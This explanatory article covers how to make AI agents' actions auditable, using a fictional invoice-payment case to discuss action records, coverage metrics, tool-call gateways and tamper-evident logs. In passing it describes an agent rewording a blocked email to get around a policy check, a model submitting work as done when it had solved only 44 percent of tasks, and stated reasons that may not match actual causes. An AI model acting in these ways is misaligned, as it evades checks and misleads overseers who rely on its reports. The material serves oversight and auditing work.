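# Auditable records for AI agents: memory, handoffs and policy versions

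## What an AI agent's records are for

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and act on other systems. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions with text, an agent may look up a customer in a database, draft and send an email, or pay an invoice, and it uses the result of each step to choose the next. Organizations give agents such work so that people don't have to supervise every step. When a payment or an email later turns out to be wrong, often no person saw it happen, and whoever investigates depends on the records that the systems kept at the time.

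The software around the model is called the harness. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines it as the system that takes in inputs, directs the tool calls and returns the results. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request to call a tool, the harness makes the call and gives the model the result. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of harness logs, points out that the harness also records what happened. An action record is the entry for one action, ideally with its arguments, its result, the time and the authority under which the agent acted.

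### Memory, handoffs, policies and grants

A language model does not by itself remember one task when it starts the next. It can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and that text is gone when the session ends. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, a store outside the model that outlasts the session and from which the agent retrieves what looks relevant. A memory entry is one item in that store, such as a customer's preference, the layout of a code repository, or a company rule in the agent's own paraphrase. Zhou and colleagues also note that traces of past work can become memory, and that memory affects which procedures the agent uses next. An error in one task can therefore carry over into another weeks later.

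A handoff is the transfer of a task, with its context and authority, from one agent to another, or to a service or person. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a page in the manual for the company's agent-building toolkit, gives the example of a customer support app with separate agents for order status, refunds and common questions. The toolkit presents each possible handoff to the model as a tool, so the model passes a customer to the refund agent by calling "transfer_to_refund_agent". In a log this can look like any other tool call, but the receiving agent can read the conversation so far and add messages to it, according to *Multi Agent*, a documentation page from the UK's AI Security Institute. In the OpenAI toolkit the receiver gets the entire history by default, but developers can add a filter that changes it. Two handoffs logged under the same name may therefore have given the receiving agent quite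 different information.

A policy is a set of rules about what an organization's people and agents may do. Organizations revise their policies, so a reference to "the spending policy" is ambiguous unless it includes the policy version. A policy version is one fixed text with an identifier and a period in which it was in force.

A policy states a general rule, whereas a grant gives one party a particular permission, specifying who may do what and for how long. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) explains that in OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access on someone's behalf, an authorization server issues each permission as a grant. The software carries the grant in an access token, which the recipient can verify by checking a signature or asking the server. If a policy requires a manager's approval for large payments, the matching grant would be the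 permission the server issued after a particular manager approved a particular payment.

### A constructed example: the Norden invoice

The following example is fictional. A firm uses a purchasing agent to handle suppliers' invoices and a payment agent to pay them. The payment agent sends payments through a payment gateway, which holds its own copy of the firm's spending policy, S-2. One of the suppliers is Norden.

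| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 February | The purchasing agent stores memory entry M-17: "Norden invoices under €10,000 need no second approval" |
| 10 March, 09:00 | Version 4 of spending policy S-2 lowers that limit to €5,000 |
| 12 March, 10:02 | The purchasing agent hands an €8,400 Norden invoice to the payment agent, which pays it without a second approval |
| 12 March, 18:00 | The payment gateway loads version 4 |

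The invoice amount is between the old limit and the new one. The payment went out a little over two days after the policy changed and about eight hours before the change reached the gateway. The four events are consistent with the agent relying on a stale memory and the gateway letting the payment through because its policy was also stale. They do not establish this explanation, because they do not show that the purchasing agent retrieved M-17 on 12 March or that anybody had set up the gateway to check for a second approval.

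### Debugging logs and evidence

The firm will almost certainly have logs, because developers need them to find faults. They are collected by observability tools, which *LEDGER* (2026), a proposal for organizing such material, says capture prompts, tool calls, model responses, intermediate outputs and errors. This is often enough for an engineer, who knows the system and can run the task again. If the log has a gap, she can add code to record what was missing on the next run. An auditor, or a supplier in a dispute, needs to know what happened in one particular run that is already over. *LEDGER* argues that such a reviewer needs a further layer, which links each claim about the work to the records that support it.

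Arranging a log better does not help if the log itself is wrong. Dai and colleagues borrow the courtroom term "hearsay" for a record backed only by the word of whoever wrote it. They call a record "evidentiary" if someone who was not there can check it without trusting the writer. They used language models to search the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for evidentiary records and found none. Thirteen frameworks had nothing close, and the other three kept an append-only log that the framework itself wrote. A model from a second vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that passed, but the study's human reviewers did not check whether records were evidentiary.

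The same study shows that a log can be useful for debugging even when its readers cannot reliably tell whether it is true. Three language models read the logs of coding tasks and named the fault in 91, 74 and 81 percent of the runs. Dai and colleagues then carefully altered single entries. The model that best distinguished altered logs from clean ones flagged about half of the altered ones.

A log can mislead even if nobody has tampered with it. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that finishes by saying "Your flight has been booked". The agent has succeeded only if a reservation exists in the airline's database, or in whatever system holds the bookings. In the Norden case, the bank's statement would provide the same check on the payment agent's log. Such a statement is an independent record, meaning an account of the same actions from a system that neither the agent nor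 its harness controls.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents*, an April 2026 position paper by Nian, Yuan and colleagues, distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, meaning that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. A system has auditability when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what the system did, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

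In practice, the firm can start auditing the Norden payment whenever it likes, but its systems had to be auditable on 12 March. Nian and colleagues stress that reconstruction cannot add a field that nobody captured or retroactively protect a record that anyone could edit.

Nian and colleagues' central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. The definitions make this nearly a tautology, so the disagreement is over how much effort auditability deserves. A sceptic might put the effort into blocking bad actions instead. Nian and colleagues also favour blocking, but they reply that a system must still explain the actions it blocks and keep a trace of those it allows. Another sceptic might put the effort into alignment, training models to act as their developers and users intend. The reply to this is that many failures come from outside the model, from changing services,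 updated tools and human approvals. The Norden case supports this, since even a perfectly behaved payment agent would have been working with a gateway that held the old policy.

### The five questions

Nian and colleagues write the result of a completed audit as a verdict with five parts:

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

Here *s* is the action under audit, *c* is the context in which it took place, and *ν* is the finding that it complied with or violated a stated policy. The person, component or chain of components responsible for the action is *r*, and *σ* is the supporting record's protection against alteration, which helps an auditor decide whether to trust the evidence. Nian and colleagues attach metrics to each of these five parts and argue that an audit fails if any is missing. They treat other candidates for the list, such as privacy, as limits on how an organization may keep records.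 They concede that they have no formal proof that the list is complete and that they have not yet carried out a full audit of a deployed system.

To establish what happened, the firm needs more than a record that money left the account. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows a database call but neither the query nor the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action. With a conventional payment program, an engineer could often fill such a gap by running the same code on the same invoice. A language model may produce a different result the second time, and an agent with memory also starts from whatever its store held at that moment. The history of this payment began more than five weeks earlier, in a different task, and involves two agents. The firm needs to know whether the purchasing agent retrieved M-17 that morning, and whether it passed on the bare invoice, the whole conversation,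 or a remark that no second approval was necessary.

Context means the steps around the action. Suppose an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewords the email, and a person approves the second attempt. According to the paper, if the log holds only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell a run with no blocked attempts from a retry that got around the policy. If a log shows no refusals, either none occurred or nobody recorded them. The firm would have to know whether the payment agent had tried to pay the Norden invoice before 10:02, and whether anything had blocked it.

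Memory adds a complication, because a false entry can cause an action without supporting it. For this reason, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on tracing agents, distinguishes between what happened, what influenced an outcome and what evidence supports it. Proof that the agent used M-17 would explain the payment without justifying it. The firm would still have to find out where the sentence came from. A manager may have dictated it on 3 February, the agent may have inferred it from a run of earlier approvals, or it may have arrived in an email from Norden.

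Whether the payment complied depends on which policy version applied. In ordinary software, the limit would typically be in the program or its configuration, where an engineer could look it up. This firm had one limit in the policy text, possibly another in the gateway's copy, and a third in M-17, and these could have differed for 57 hours. The firm's own rules about when a policy takes effect must determine whether version 4 governed the payment as soon as it changed the limit or only once the gateway had loaded it. Those rules need to be recorded too.

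Nian and colleagues consider only structural policies, which a machine can check from recorded fields, such as a rule that a certain tool requires prior approval. Their method does not cover a ban on revealing anything that could identify a customer. Even a structural rule can be impossible to check if the log lacks a field it depends on. The verdict is then undecidable because the surviving records fit both compliance and violation, and an auditor who reported a violation would be guessing.

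Responsibility was hard to assign long before there were AI agents. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing harm in systems of several agents, traces the difficulty to what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no one of them is clearly responsible. Learning systems make it harder still to hold anyone accountable for a harm. Nian and colleagues describe a chain that may run from a user to an agent, then to a skill (a reusable package of instructions), a tool and an outside service. Logs tend to show only the last link, here the payment agent, which may have just followed the instructions the purchasing agent passed on. The firm must also consider whoever supplied the content of M-17, whoever should have reviewed it when the policy changed, and the team that left the gateway on its old copy until the evening of 12 March. Records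 can show what each of them did, but Zhao and colleagues caution that determining whether a policy was followed does not establish intent or legal liability.

All of these answers depend on whether the evidence can be trusted. Techniques such as hash chains can expose later edits to a log, but a memory store is meant to be updated, and the agent may have overwritten M-17 since the payment. A policy page on an internal website may show only the current text. After a handoff there may be two logs, timestamped by clocks that disagree by more than the interval in dispute. The firm therefore has to establish whether it can show that M-17 read the same on 12 March as it does now, and whether any system other than the gateway recorded that version 4 arrived there at 18:00.

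## Recording each action and the reasons given for it

When the payment agent pays the Norden invoice, the model's request specifies the payment tool, the payee and the amount, €8,400. The harness sends this request to the payment gateway, which checks the agent's grant and any rules the gateway holds, then refuses the request or forwards it to the bank. The bank moves the money and returns a confirmation by the same route. The firm can record the call at any of these points, but the information available differs at each one.

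### Where to record a tool call

Only the harness handles everything the model receives and produces. Its log can include requests that went no further than the harness, as well as the steps before and after the payment. However, the harness has only the payment service's reply as evidence of the payment's effect. Its log also misses actions that bypass the harness. If an agent may write and run scripts, a script could contact the payment service directly, and the log might contain only the command that started the script.

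A gateway sits between the harness and the tools. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes one that works with many kinds of tool. Developers load a small piece of client code into the harness. This code catches each tool request in the model's reply, sends the tool's name and arguments to the gateway, and suspends the agent until the gateway answers. The gateway extracts all the text from the arguments, scans it for 22 patterns typical of attacks, and checks the call against the firm's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. A gateway log can therefore include blocked calls, which never reach the receiving service.

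AEGIS does not cover calls made outside its client code. *ElephantBroker* (2026), a proposed software platform for agents, has a similar check in the harness and adds a second one between the agent and the model provider. The second check scans the model's replies for tool requests that would bypass the first. Finding a request there does not show whether any system carried it out.

The receiving service, here the bank, has the best evidence of whether money moved, when, and to which account. But it may not be able to tell which agent made the request, because all the firm's payments could arrive under the same credentials. It also has no record of the handoff or of memory entry M-17.

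The logs of the harness, the gateway and the bank can disagree even if each one is accurate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes between sending a request, its effect outside the system, and saving the result. If the harness crashes after the bank has paid but before the harness has saved the confirmation, its log shows a request without a result, and an auditor cannot tell from that log whether Norden received the money. A replacement process that tries again could pay the invoice twice. In the design Jarmak describes, the system records the planned payment and an identifier for the operation before it sends anything. A retry uses the same identifier, so the receiving service can return the earlier result instead of making a second payment.

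### What an action record should contain

The following fields would let the firm reconstruct the Norden payment and connect it to the rest of the case.

| Field | Entry for the Norden payment | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The payment agent | Which agent made the call |
| Initiating user | The employee whose invoices the agents were handling | On whose behalf it acted |
| Tool | The payment tool | What kind of action it was |
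| Arguments | Norden's account, the invoice number, €8,400 | What exactly the agent requested |
| Result | The bank's confirmation, or an error | Whether the request succeeded |
| Time | 12 March, 10:02, and the clock used | The order of events |
| Correlation identifier | An identifier shared with the purchasing agent's steps | Which other records belong to the same task |
| Model version | The exact model that produced the request | Which model to use in a later test |
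| Harness version | The software release and its settings | Which tools, filters and retry rules applied |
| Grant | The permission presented to the gateway | Whether the agent had authority to pay |
| Policy version | Version 3 of S-2, the gateway's copy at the time | Which limit the gateway could have applied |

The correlation identifier covers the whole task, whereas Jarmak's operation identifier covers one intended payment and all attempts to make it. A firm needs both to distinguish two payments in one task from two attempts at the same payment. A shared identifier also lets the firm give different people different extracts from the same records. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that an outsider affected by an action may need to know only what concerned them, which authority the agent claimed, which organization is responsible and how to seek a correction.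 Norden could receive this information without seeing the firm's other invoices.

A log can have all these fields for each successful call and still leave out much of the run. According to Nian and colleagues, current traces rarely mark retries, fallbacks, approvals or handoffs as separate phases. An entry for a retry should identify the earlier attempt and show what changed, because repeating a payment after a lost connection differs from altering one that the gateway refused. For a blocked attempt, the log should keep the refused arguments and the rule that blocked them. A fallback may switch the agent to a backup model partway through a task, so a single model version recorded for the whole session could be wrong for some calls.

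An approval entry should name the person, the time, and the payee and amount the person saw, and show that the agent was waiting for the answer. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a checkpoint placed after a payment records consent too late. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate, which can stop an action, from an advisory review, which may record a rejection while the action remains possible. A log that holds only the word "approved" and a name would not show these differences.

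Public descriptions of agent systems also cover traces much more often than points of intervention. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, manuals and other public documents. They could clearly see monitoring traces in 37 of them, the placement of checkpoints in 6, and a means of recovering from a wrong action in 2. They chose documents with a lot of technical detail, so the sample is not representative. The counts also don't show how common checkpoints are in practice, since companies may have controls that they don't describe in public.

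### Measuring what a log leaves out

Nian and colleagues define separate measures for missing actions and missing fields. Action coverage is the share of policy-relevant actions that left any trace in the record. Record fidelity describes how complete the surviving entries are:

*action coverage* = relevant actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant actions

*record fidelity* = the average, over the recorded actions, of (needed fields present ÷ needed fields)

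Suppose that five actions on the morning of 12 March are relevant to the firm's policies, and that reconstructing each one requires four fields: the tool, its arguments, the result and the time.

| Action | Fields in the log | Share of needed fields |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the supplier | All four | 4/4 |
| Hand over the invoice | Tool and time | 2/4 |
| Check Norden's bank details | None | No entry |
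| Pay the invoice | All four | 4/4 |
| Email a payment notice to Norden | Tool and time | 2/4 |

Four of the five actions have an entry, so action coverage is 4/5, or 0.8. Record fidelity is (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 4, or 0.75. The bank-details check has no entry to assess, so it does not lower fidelity. For the same reason, the firm could raise fidelity by logging less. If the harness stopped recording the email, fidelity would rise to 0.83 while coverage fell to 0.6. The firm should therefore read the two numbers together. It should also look at which actions are missing, because coverage would still be 0.8 if the missing entry were the payment.

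Lifecycle coverage applies the same idea to phases, which are unbroken stretches of steps of the same kind. It is the share of phases whose existence and kind an auditor can infer from the record. If the payment agent had tried to pay, been refused, gotten approval and then paid, a log with only the final payment would have a lifecycle coverage of 1/4. Nian and colleagues note that a run with 90 percent lifecycle coverage might be missing one step or a thousand, so they pair this measure with "gap burden", the total length of the missing phases in steps or in time.

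All these calculations need a list of what really happened, which can't come from the log being assessed. The firm could stage a test with known refusals, retries and approvals, then check which ones appear in the log. For real payments, it could compare the harness log with the gateway's log and the bank's statement, but it would miss any action absent from all three. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may help distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded. They regard this as an open problem.

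### How one missing field can block a verdict

Good scores on these measures do not guarantee that an auditor can check a particular rule. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule requires a field that none of the relevant entries contain, the rule is undecidable from that log.

Let *F* be the set of fields the rule requires and *R* the set of all fields recorded about the relevant steps. An auditor can decide the rule only if *F* ⊆ *R*, meaning that every required field is in the record. If a field *f* is in *F* but not in *R*, the verdict is undecidable. Logging more events of the same form does not help, because none of them adds *f* to *R*. Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result, but it means that whoever designs the log format decides, often without realizing it, which rules anyone can later check.

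Version 4 of the spending policy requires a second approval for a Norden invoice of €5,000 or more. To check the €8,400 payment against this rule, an auditor needs to know the amount and whether anyone gave a second approval. Suppose nobody did, and the log records the payee, amount, time and result of 100,000 payments but has no field for approvals. The log would look the same if a manager had given the second approval, so the auditor can't tell whether the payment broke the rule, and another 100,000 payments in the same format wouldn't help.

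If software leaves the approval field blank both when nobody approved a payment and when it failed to save an approval, readers cannot tell the two cases apart. The field therefore needs an explicit value for "none". The approval can be recorded in a system separate from the payment log, provided that a shared identifier links it to the payment, because the proposition concerns all surviving entries taken together.

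The proposition treats every field in a rule as necessary, which is too strict for some cases. A €3,000 payment complies with this rule whether or not anyone approved it, so the amount alone is enough to show compliance. The list of required fields should therefore depend on the case as well as the rule. For the €8,400 invoice, the list should also include the policy version, because the old limit allowed an unapproved payment of that size and the new one forbade it.

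### What recording costs

Keeping detailed records added little delay in a test by Yuan and colleagues, who sent 1,000 tool calls in a row through a local installation of AEGIS. The median added delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and for 99 percent of the calls it was at most 23.1 milliseconds. (A chart in the same paper gives slightly lower figures, 8.1 and 20.8.) These figures include the trip to the gateway, the scan and the check against the rules. By comparison, they estimate that a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. A gateway in a distant data centre would add more delay, but probably not enough to matter to a firm paying invoices.

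Writing the entry may take only a tiny part of that time. *Governed MCP* (2026), a design that builds checks on tool calls into an operating system, reports that adding an entry to a log protected against later edits takes 0.73 microseconds. This figure covers one operation inside one machine, so it is not directly comparable with the AEGIS result. Neither figure covers storing the records or having people read them.

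Human review takes much longer than either. When AEGIS holds a call for a person to review, the client code checks for a decision every two seconds and stops waiting after five minutes. Unnecessary holds and blocks therefore matter more to a firm than a few milliseconds on every call. On 500 harmless calls, AEGIS produced six false alarms, a rate of 1.2 percent. All six were legitimate database queries with an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack. The rate would probably be higher for an agent that writes many such queries, and might be zero for one that only pays invoices.

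AEGIS also blocked all 48 attacks in its test. This is weak evidence that it would block new ones, because Yuan and colleagues drew the attacks from documented techniques and the scanner looks for known patterns. They acknowledge that it may miss new variants. Two of the three AEGIS researchers also belong to Nian and colleagues' team, which uses AEGIS as evidence that auditable agents are practical and calls for independent replication.

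These tests measured delay and blocking, and did not score the records for coverage or fidelity. Nian and colleagues say the records contain the tool's name, its full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision, and mark which calls were blocked or held. The records identify the agent that made the call and its session, but not the whole chain of agents and people behind it. For the Norden payment, they would lead an auditor to the payment agent but not necessarily to the purchasing agent.

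### Common trace formats

The harness, the gateway and the approval system may come from different vendors and use different names for the same field. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops shared formats for monitoring software, is working on a common vocabulary for AI systems. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, from OpenTelemetry, defines a span for a call to a model, including a call in which the model requests a tool. The tool's execution has its own span. An auditor who finds a request without a matching execution can investigate whether something blocked the tool call or part of the trace is missing.

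The vocabulary is still changing. A history of the conventions by the database vendor Greptime (2026) lists changes in each of five successive releases. One renamed the field for the model's provider, another added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools), and a later one required each tool-execution span's name to include the tool's name. The conventions still had "Development" status in May 2026. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on the vendor TrueFoundry's website, Boyu Wang (2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June so they could develop at their own pace. That repository had no official release as of 21 August.

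Firms can use the conventions in the meantime. The monitoring company Honeycomb says in its documentation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can send data in OpenTelemetry's format and sets many of the AI fields itself, including the conversation identifier, the model and the tool name. Honeycomb also explains how to rename fields that don't follow the conventions before the data reaches its service. Renaming is convenient for debugging, but for an audit the firm should also keep the original data and note which version of the conventions it used. Otherwise an auditor comparing records from different months may mistake a renamed field for a missing one.

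A shared format also does not ensure that anyone fills in the fields. A firm that wants its traces to include the grant and the policy version has to check that its harness and gateway supply them.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

Suppose the payment agent's log contains the sentence "This invoice is under €10,000, so it needs no second approval." If the log is accurate, the model produced that sentence, but the reason stated in it may not be what caused the payment.

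If the model wrote the sentence after paying, in response to a request for an explanation, the sentence cannot have caused the payment. The model would have written it from the text then available, including the record of the payment, and could just as easily have written a plausible explanation for a different action. If the model wrote the sentence before requesting the payment, as part of what developers call a reasoning trace, the sentence was among the text from which the model produced the request and may well have influenced the payment. Anything else in the input, such as the purchasing agent's message or an instruction to clear invoices by noon, may also have influenced the payment, even if the model didn't mention it.

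Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that acted may also generate the explanation, validation and statement of confidence used to justify the action. Because all three come from the same source, they could agree with one another and still be wrong. Shi and DiFranzo studied public documents, so they cannot say how often agents give false reasons. Even with a reliable average rate, the firm would not know whether the sentence about the Norden invoice was false.

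It is easier to check whether an agent succeeded than why it acted. Jarmak reports on 1,750 runs in which four models worked on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in all of its runs, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44 percent of them. Although submitting work is not quite the same as claiming success, a firm that treated every submission as a finished task would have been wrong more often than right. The bank's statement can confirm the Norden payment, but no outside system holds a comparable record of why the model requested it.

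The firm could instead run a counterfactual test, which Jarmak describes as a way to help distinguish a plausible cause of a failure from a symptom. Suppose the payment agent's input that morning included the remark about the €10,000 limit. The firm could restore that input in a test system and run the same step 50 times with the remark and 50 times without it. If the agent skipped the second approval in 48 runs with the remark and in 5 without it, the remark would clearly have a strong influence. It would then be the likely cause of the original payment, but this wouldn't be proven, since the agent sometimes skips the approval anyway. The test requires the complete original input and the same versions of the model and harness, because a change to any of them could change the agent's behaviour.

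A stored copy of the input is stronger evidence than the model's account because it shows what information was available. If the €10,000 limit appears in the input, it may have contributed to the decision; if it doesn't, the stated reason has no visible source. Wang and colleagues propose recording a "candidate" link when information could have flowed from a source to a decision but nobody has established that the source supports the decision. An investigator can then follow the link without mistaking it for a justification.

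The gateway's part in the decision is easier to explain, provided its check is ordinary code with fixed rules, because the inputs and the rules then fully account for the result. If the gateway stores the amount, the approval status and the policy version it used, an auditor can repeat the check and should get the same answer. An entry in the approval system that names a manager and shows what she approved is better evidence of an approval than an agent's statement that it had one.

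With these records, the firm doesn't need the model's explanation to determine whether the payment complied. The explanation is still worth keeping because it can help locate the fault. If it mentions the €10,000 limit, for example, the firm would have good reason to search the memory store and the handoff message for an outdated rule. The firm needs the agent's full inputs to follow up such a lead, but these may contain personal data that the firm cannot keep indefinitely.

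## Detecting altered and missing entries

The firm's logs are useful evidence about the Norden payment only if the entries still read as they did on 12 March. Someone with access to the payment agent's log could change "Second approval: none" to "Second approval: finance manager", and an ordinary text file would show no trace of the edit. Cryptography can make such edits visible, but it can't establish that the original entry was true or that the harness recorded every payment. To check those things, the firm has to compare its log with a record from someone else.

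### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns any data into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a small change gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32-byte hashes, and nobody has found two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper about software that records agent runs, traces the idea of linking hashes into a chain to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who wanted to prove when a document existed.

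In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *entry*ᵢ)

Here *H* is the hash function, *entry*ᵢ is the text of entry *i*, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the payment agent's log has three entries. The hashes below are invented and only four characters long.

| Number | Entry | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Received Norden invoice, €8,400 | *H*(0000, entry 1) | 5c1e |
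| 2 | Second approval: none | *H*(5c1e, entry 2) | a907 |
| 3 | Paid Norden €8,400 | *H*(a907, entry 3) | 3fd2 |

Someone now changes entry 2 to "Second approval: finance manager". An auditor recalculates the chain from the start. Entry 1 still gives 5c1e, but entry 2 gives 71b4, while the log holds a907. The auditor therefore knows that entry 2 no longer matches its recorded hash.

If the editor also replaces a907 with 71b4, entry 2 passes the check. But the hash of entry 3 depends on the hash of entry 2, so the auditor now calculates e660 for entry 3 and finds 3fd2 in the log. The editor can also replace 3fd2 with e660. Entry 3 is the last entry, so no mismatch remains and the altered log passes.

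Deletion works the same way. The keeper of the log removes entry 2, recalculates the payment's hash as *H*(5c1e, entry 3), and has a valid chain of two entries, neither of which mentions approval. A hash chain therefore exposes an edit by someone who can't or doesn't recalculate the later hashes, but the keeper can always recalculate them.

The format of the entries determines how much an auditor learns from a broken chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' permissions on a separate machine, also numbers the entries and stores the previous entry's hash in each one. Its verification tool can then distinguish three faults. A gap in the numbering points to a clumsy deletion, a wrong link to the previous entry points to a partly repaired chain, and an entry that doesn't match its own hash points to a simple edit.

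A chain also protects only the data included in the hash. In a log that Dai and colleagues built for their experiments, the hash covers the text of each entry but not its time, so someone with permission to edit the database could change the time without breaking the chain. They note that adding the time to the hash would take a tiny change to the code. The omission could matter a great deal for the Norden payment, because the time helps determine which spending limit applied.

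Adding a chain to an agent takes little work. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan that writes one chained line for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. Anyone can check the file without a key or the vendor's permission. The article also notes the weakness described above, that an operator could delete a day's records, recalculate the hashes and still have a consistent file.

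### What signatures and timestamps add

A digital signature limits who can produce a valid replacement. The signer signs the data with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. If the harness signs its log, an employee who can edit the file but doesn't have the key can't forge an entry. However, the harness has the key, and its administrators can probably get it and use it to sign an altered log.

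Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey devised a partial remedy in the 1990s, in which the logging software keeps replacing its secret key and destroys the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine then can't rewrite earlier entries undetected. However, the method doesn't protect an auditor against a log keeper who was dishonest from the start and kept a copy of the first key.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a longer technical report on the recorder mentioned above, distinguishes what each kind of proof establishes. A signature proves that someone had a particular key, so an auditor needs further evidence to connect the key to a person or organization. A trusted timestamp is a timestamping service's signed statement that certain data existed at a certain time. Anyone can set up such a service and sign whatever time they like, so the auditor also needs a reason to trust the service.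 The recorder therefore reports whether a record is intact separately from whether its signer and time are trustworthy.

The verification software can itself have faults. Seyedkazemi Ardebili discloses that earlier releases sometimes accepted timestamps whose signatures they could not verify.

### Proving that a long log contains an entry

Norden might want proof that the firm's log contains its payment. With a plain hash chain, the firm would also have to supply every later entry, because the final hash depends on all of them. Those entries may concern other suppliers.

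A Merkle tree solves this problem by arranging the hashes differently. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify one for public logs of the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. The software hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. For a log of four entries, the structure is:

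*root* = *H*( *H*(*H*(*e*₁), *H*(*e*₂)), *H*(*H*(*e*₃), *H*(*e*₄)) )

(The actual specification adds a different prefix before hashing an entry than before hashing a pair, so that nobody can pass off one as the other.)

Suppose *e*₃ is the Norden payment. In an inclusion proof, the firm gives Norden the entry, the hash of *e*₄, and the combined hash of *e*₁ and *e*₂. Norden hashes the entry, combines the result with the hash of *e*₄, and combines that with the hash for the first two entries. If the final result equals the root, the log behind that root contains the payment. Norden sees only hashes of the other entries.

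A log of four entries needs two hashes, and each doubling adds one more. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a log of 1,000,000 entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. *Right to History* (2026) gives a figure of 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events in a related design by Crosby and Wallach.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with the same entries as an earlier version. Laurie and colleagues give the example of a log that grows from four entries to seven. The keeper supplies one hash, which covers the three new entries. The auditor combines it with the old root and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. Other sizes need more hashes, but at most 21 for a log of a million entries.

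Small differences in construction can undermine these proofs. In an older log format that Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes, the software duplicated the last hash whenever a level of the tree had an odd number of hashes. A log of entries *a*, *b* and *c* therefore had the same root as a log of *a*, *b*, *c* and a second *c*. The current software avoids this ambiguity by always storing the number of entries with the root, and new logs use a tree like the one above.

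A short proof also doesn't check whether the keeper's stored copies of the other entries' hashes are still correct. To check them all, the software must recalculate the root from every stored hash. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports that this takes about 1.4 seconds for a million entries, or 1.9 seconds including the database. He withdrew an earlier target of 200 milliseconds and recommends running the full check as a scheduled audit. A dishonest keeper can rebuild a long log almost as quickly.

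### Checkpoints outside the keeper's control

To stop the keeper from quietly rebuilding the log, someone else has to hold part of it. A checkpoint, in this sense, is the length and latest hash of a log, lodged with a party that the log's keeper does not control. (It has nothing to do with the points at which an agent waits for approval.)

Suppose the firm sends the checkpoint "3 entries, 3fd2" to an outside party at 10:05 on 12 March. If somebody later deletes the approval entry and recalculates the chain, the log has only two entries. If they edit the entry instead, the log still has three entries, but the last hash is e660 instead of 3fd2. In both cases, the log no longer matches the checkpoint. If the log has grown since the checkpoint, the auditor recalculates the chain up to entry 3 and compares the result with the checkpoint.

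A checkpoint protects only the entries that existed when the firm lodged it. If the firm waited until midnight, someone would have almost 14 hours after the payment to rewrite the log without detection. Frequent checkpoints shorten this window, and each takes little storage because it consists of two small values.

The choice of outside party matters more. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes storing hashes on a blockchain, notes that an auditor must still trust the operator if the operator controls the append-only log. It lists timestamping services and public transparency logs as alternatives to a blockchain, each of which requires trusting different parties. *aiAuthZ* suggests a public log or storage in which nobody can overwrite a file. Help Net Security likewise notes that a halo-record witness run by the vendor may reassure the vendor but proves nothing to its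 customers. Kuan has a financial interest in this argument because he hopes to fund the project with a paid witness service, but the three-entry example shows that it is correct.

Even with outside checkpoints, the firm could cheat by keeping two versions of its log and lodging a checkpoint for one with its auditor and for the other with Norden. Each would see a log that matches its own checkpoint. Laurie and colleagues warn that a log can show different clients inconsistent views, but they leave the remedy out of their specification. To guard against this, the auditor and Norden could compare checkpoints or accept only those signed by several independent witnesses.

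The shorter *NovaFabric* paper says that the recorder uses this witness method, but the technical report calls the method experimental and says that the root stored with an ordinary record is neither signed nor witnessed. A firm that buys such software should find out which checkpoints outsiders actually receive.

### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the software wrote them. It is complete if it contains every action it is supposed to cover. If the harness never wrote an entry for the Norden payment, the chain, the signatures and the checkpoints could all still be valid, because they only protect entries that were written.

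Designers of sealed logs differ in how clearly they distinguish the integrity of recorded entries from the completeness of the record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and guarantees only the integrity of events that reach the recorder. *Mandato* (2026), which combines a hash chain with timestamped checkpoints, says that an auditor can verify both without trusting the operator. The chain and checkpoints support that claim only in a narrow sense, because an auditor can use them to detect that an entry disappeared after a checkpoint covered it, but not that an action never produced an entry.

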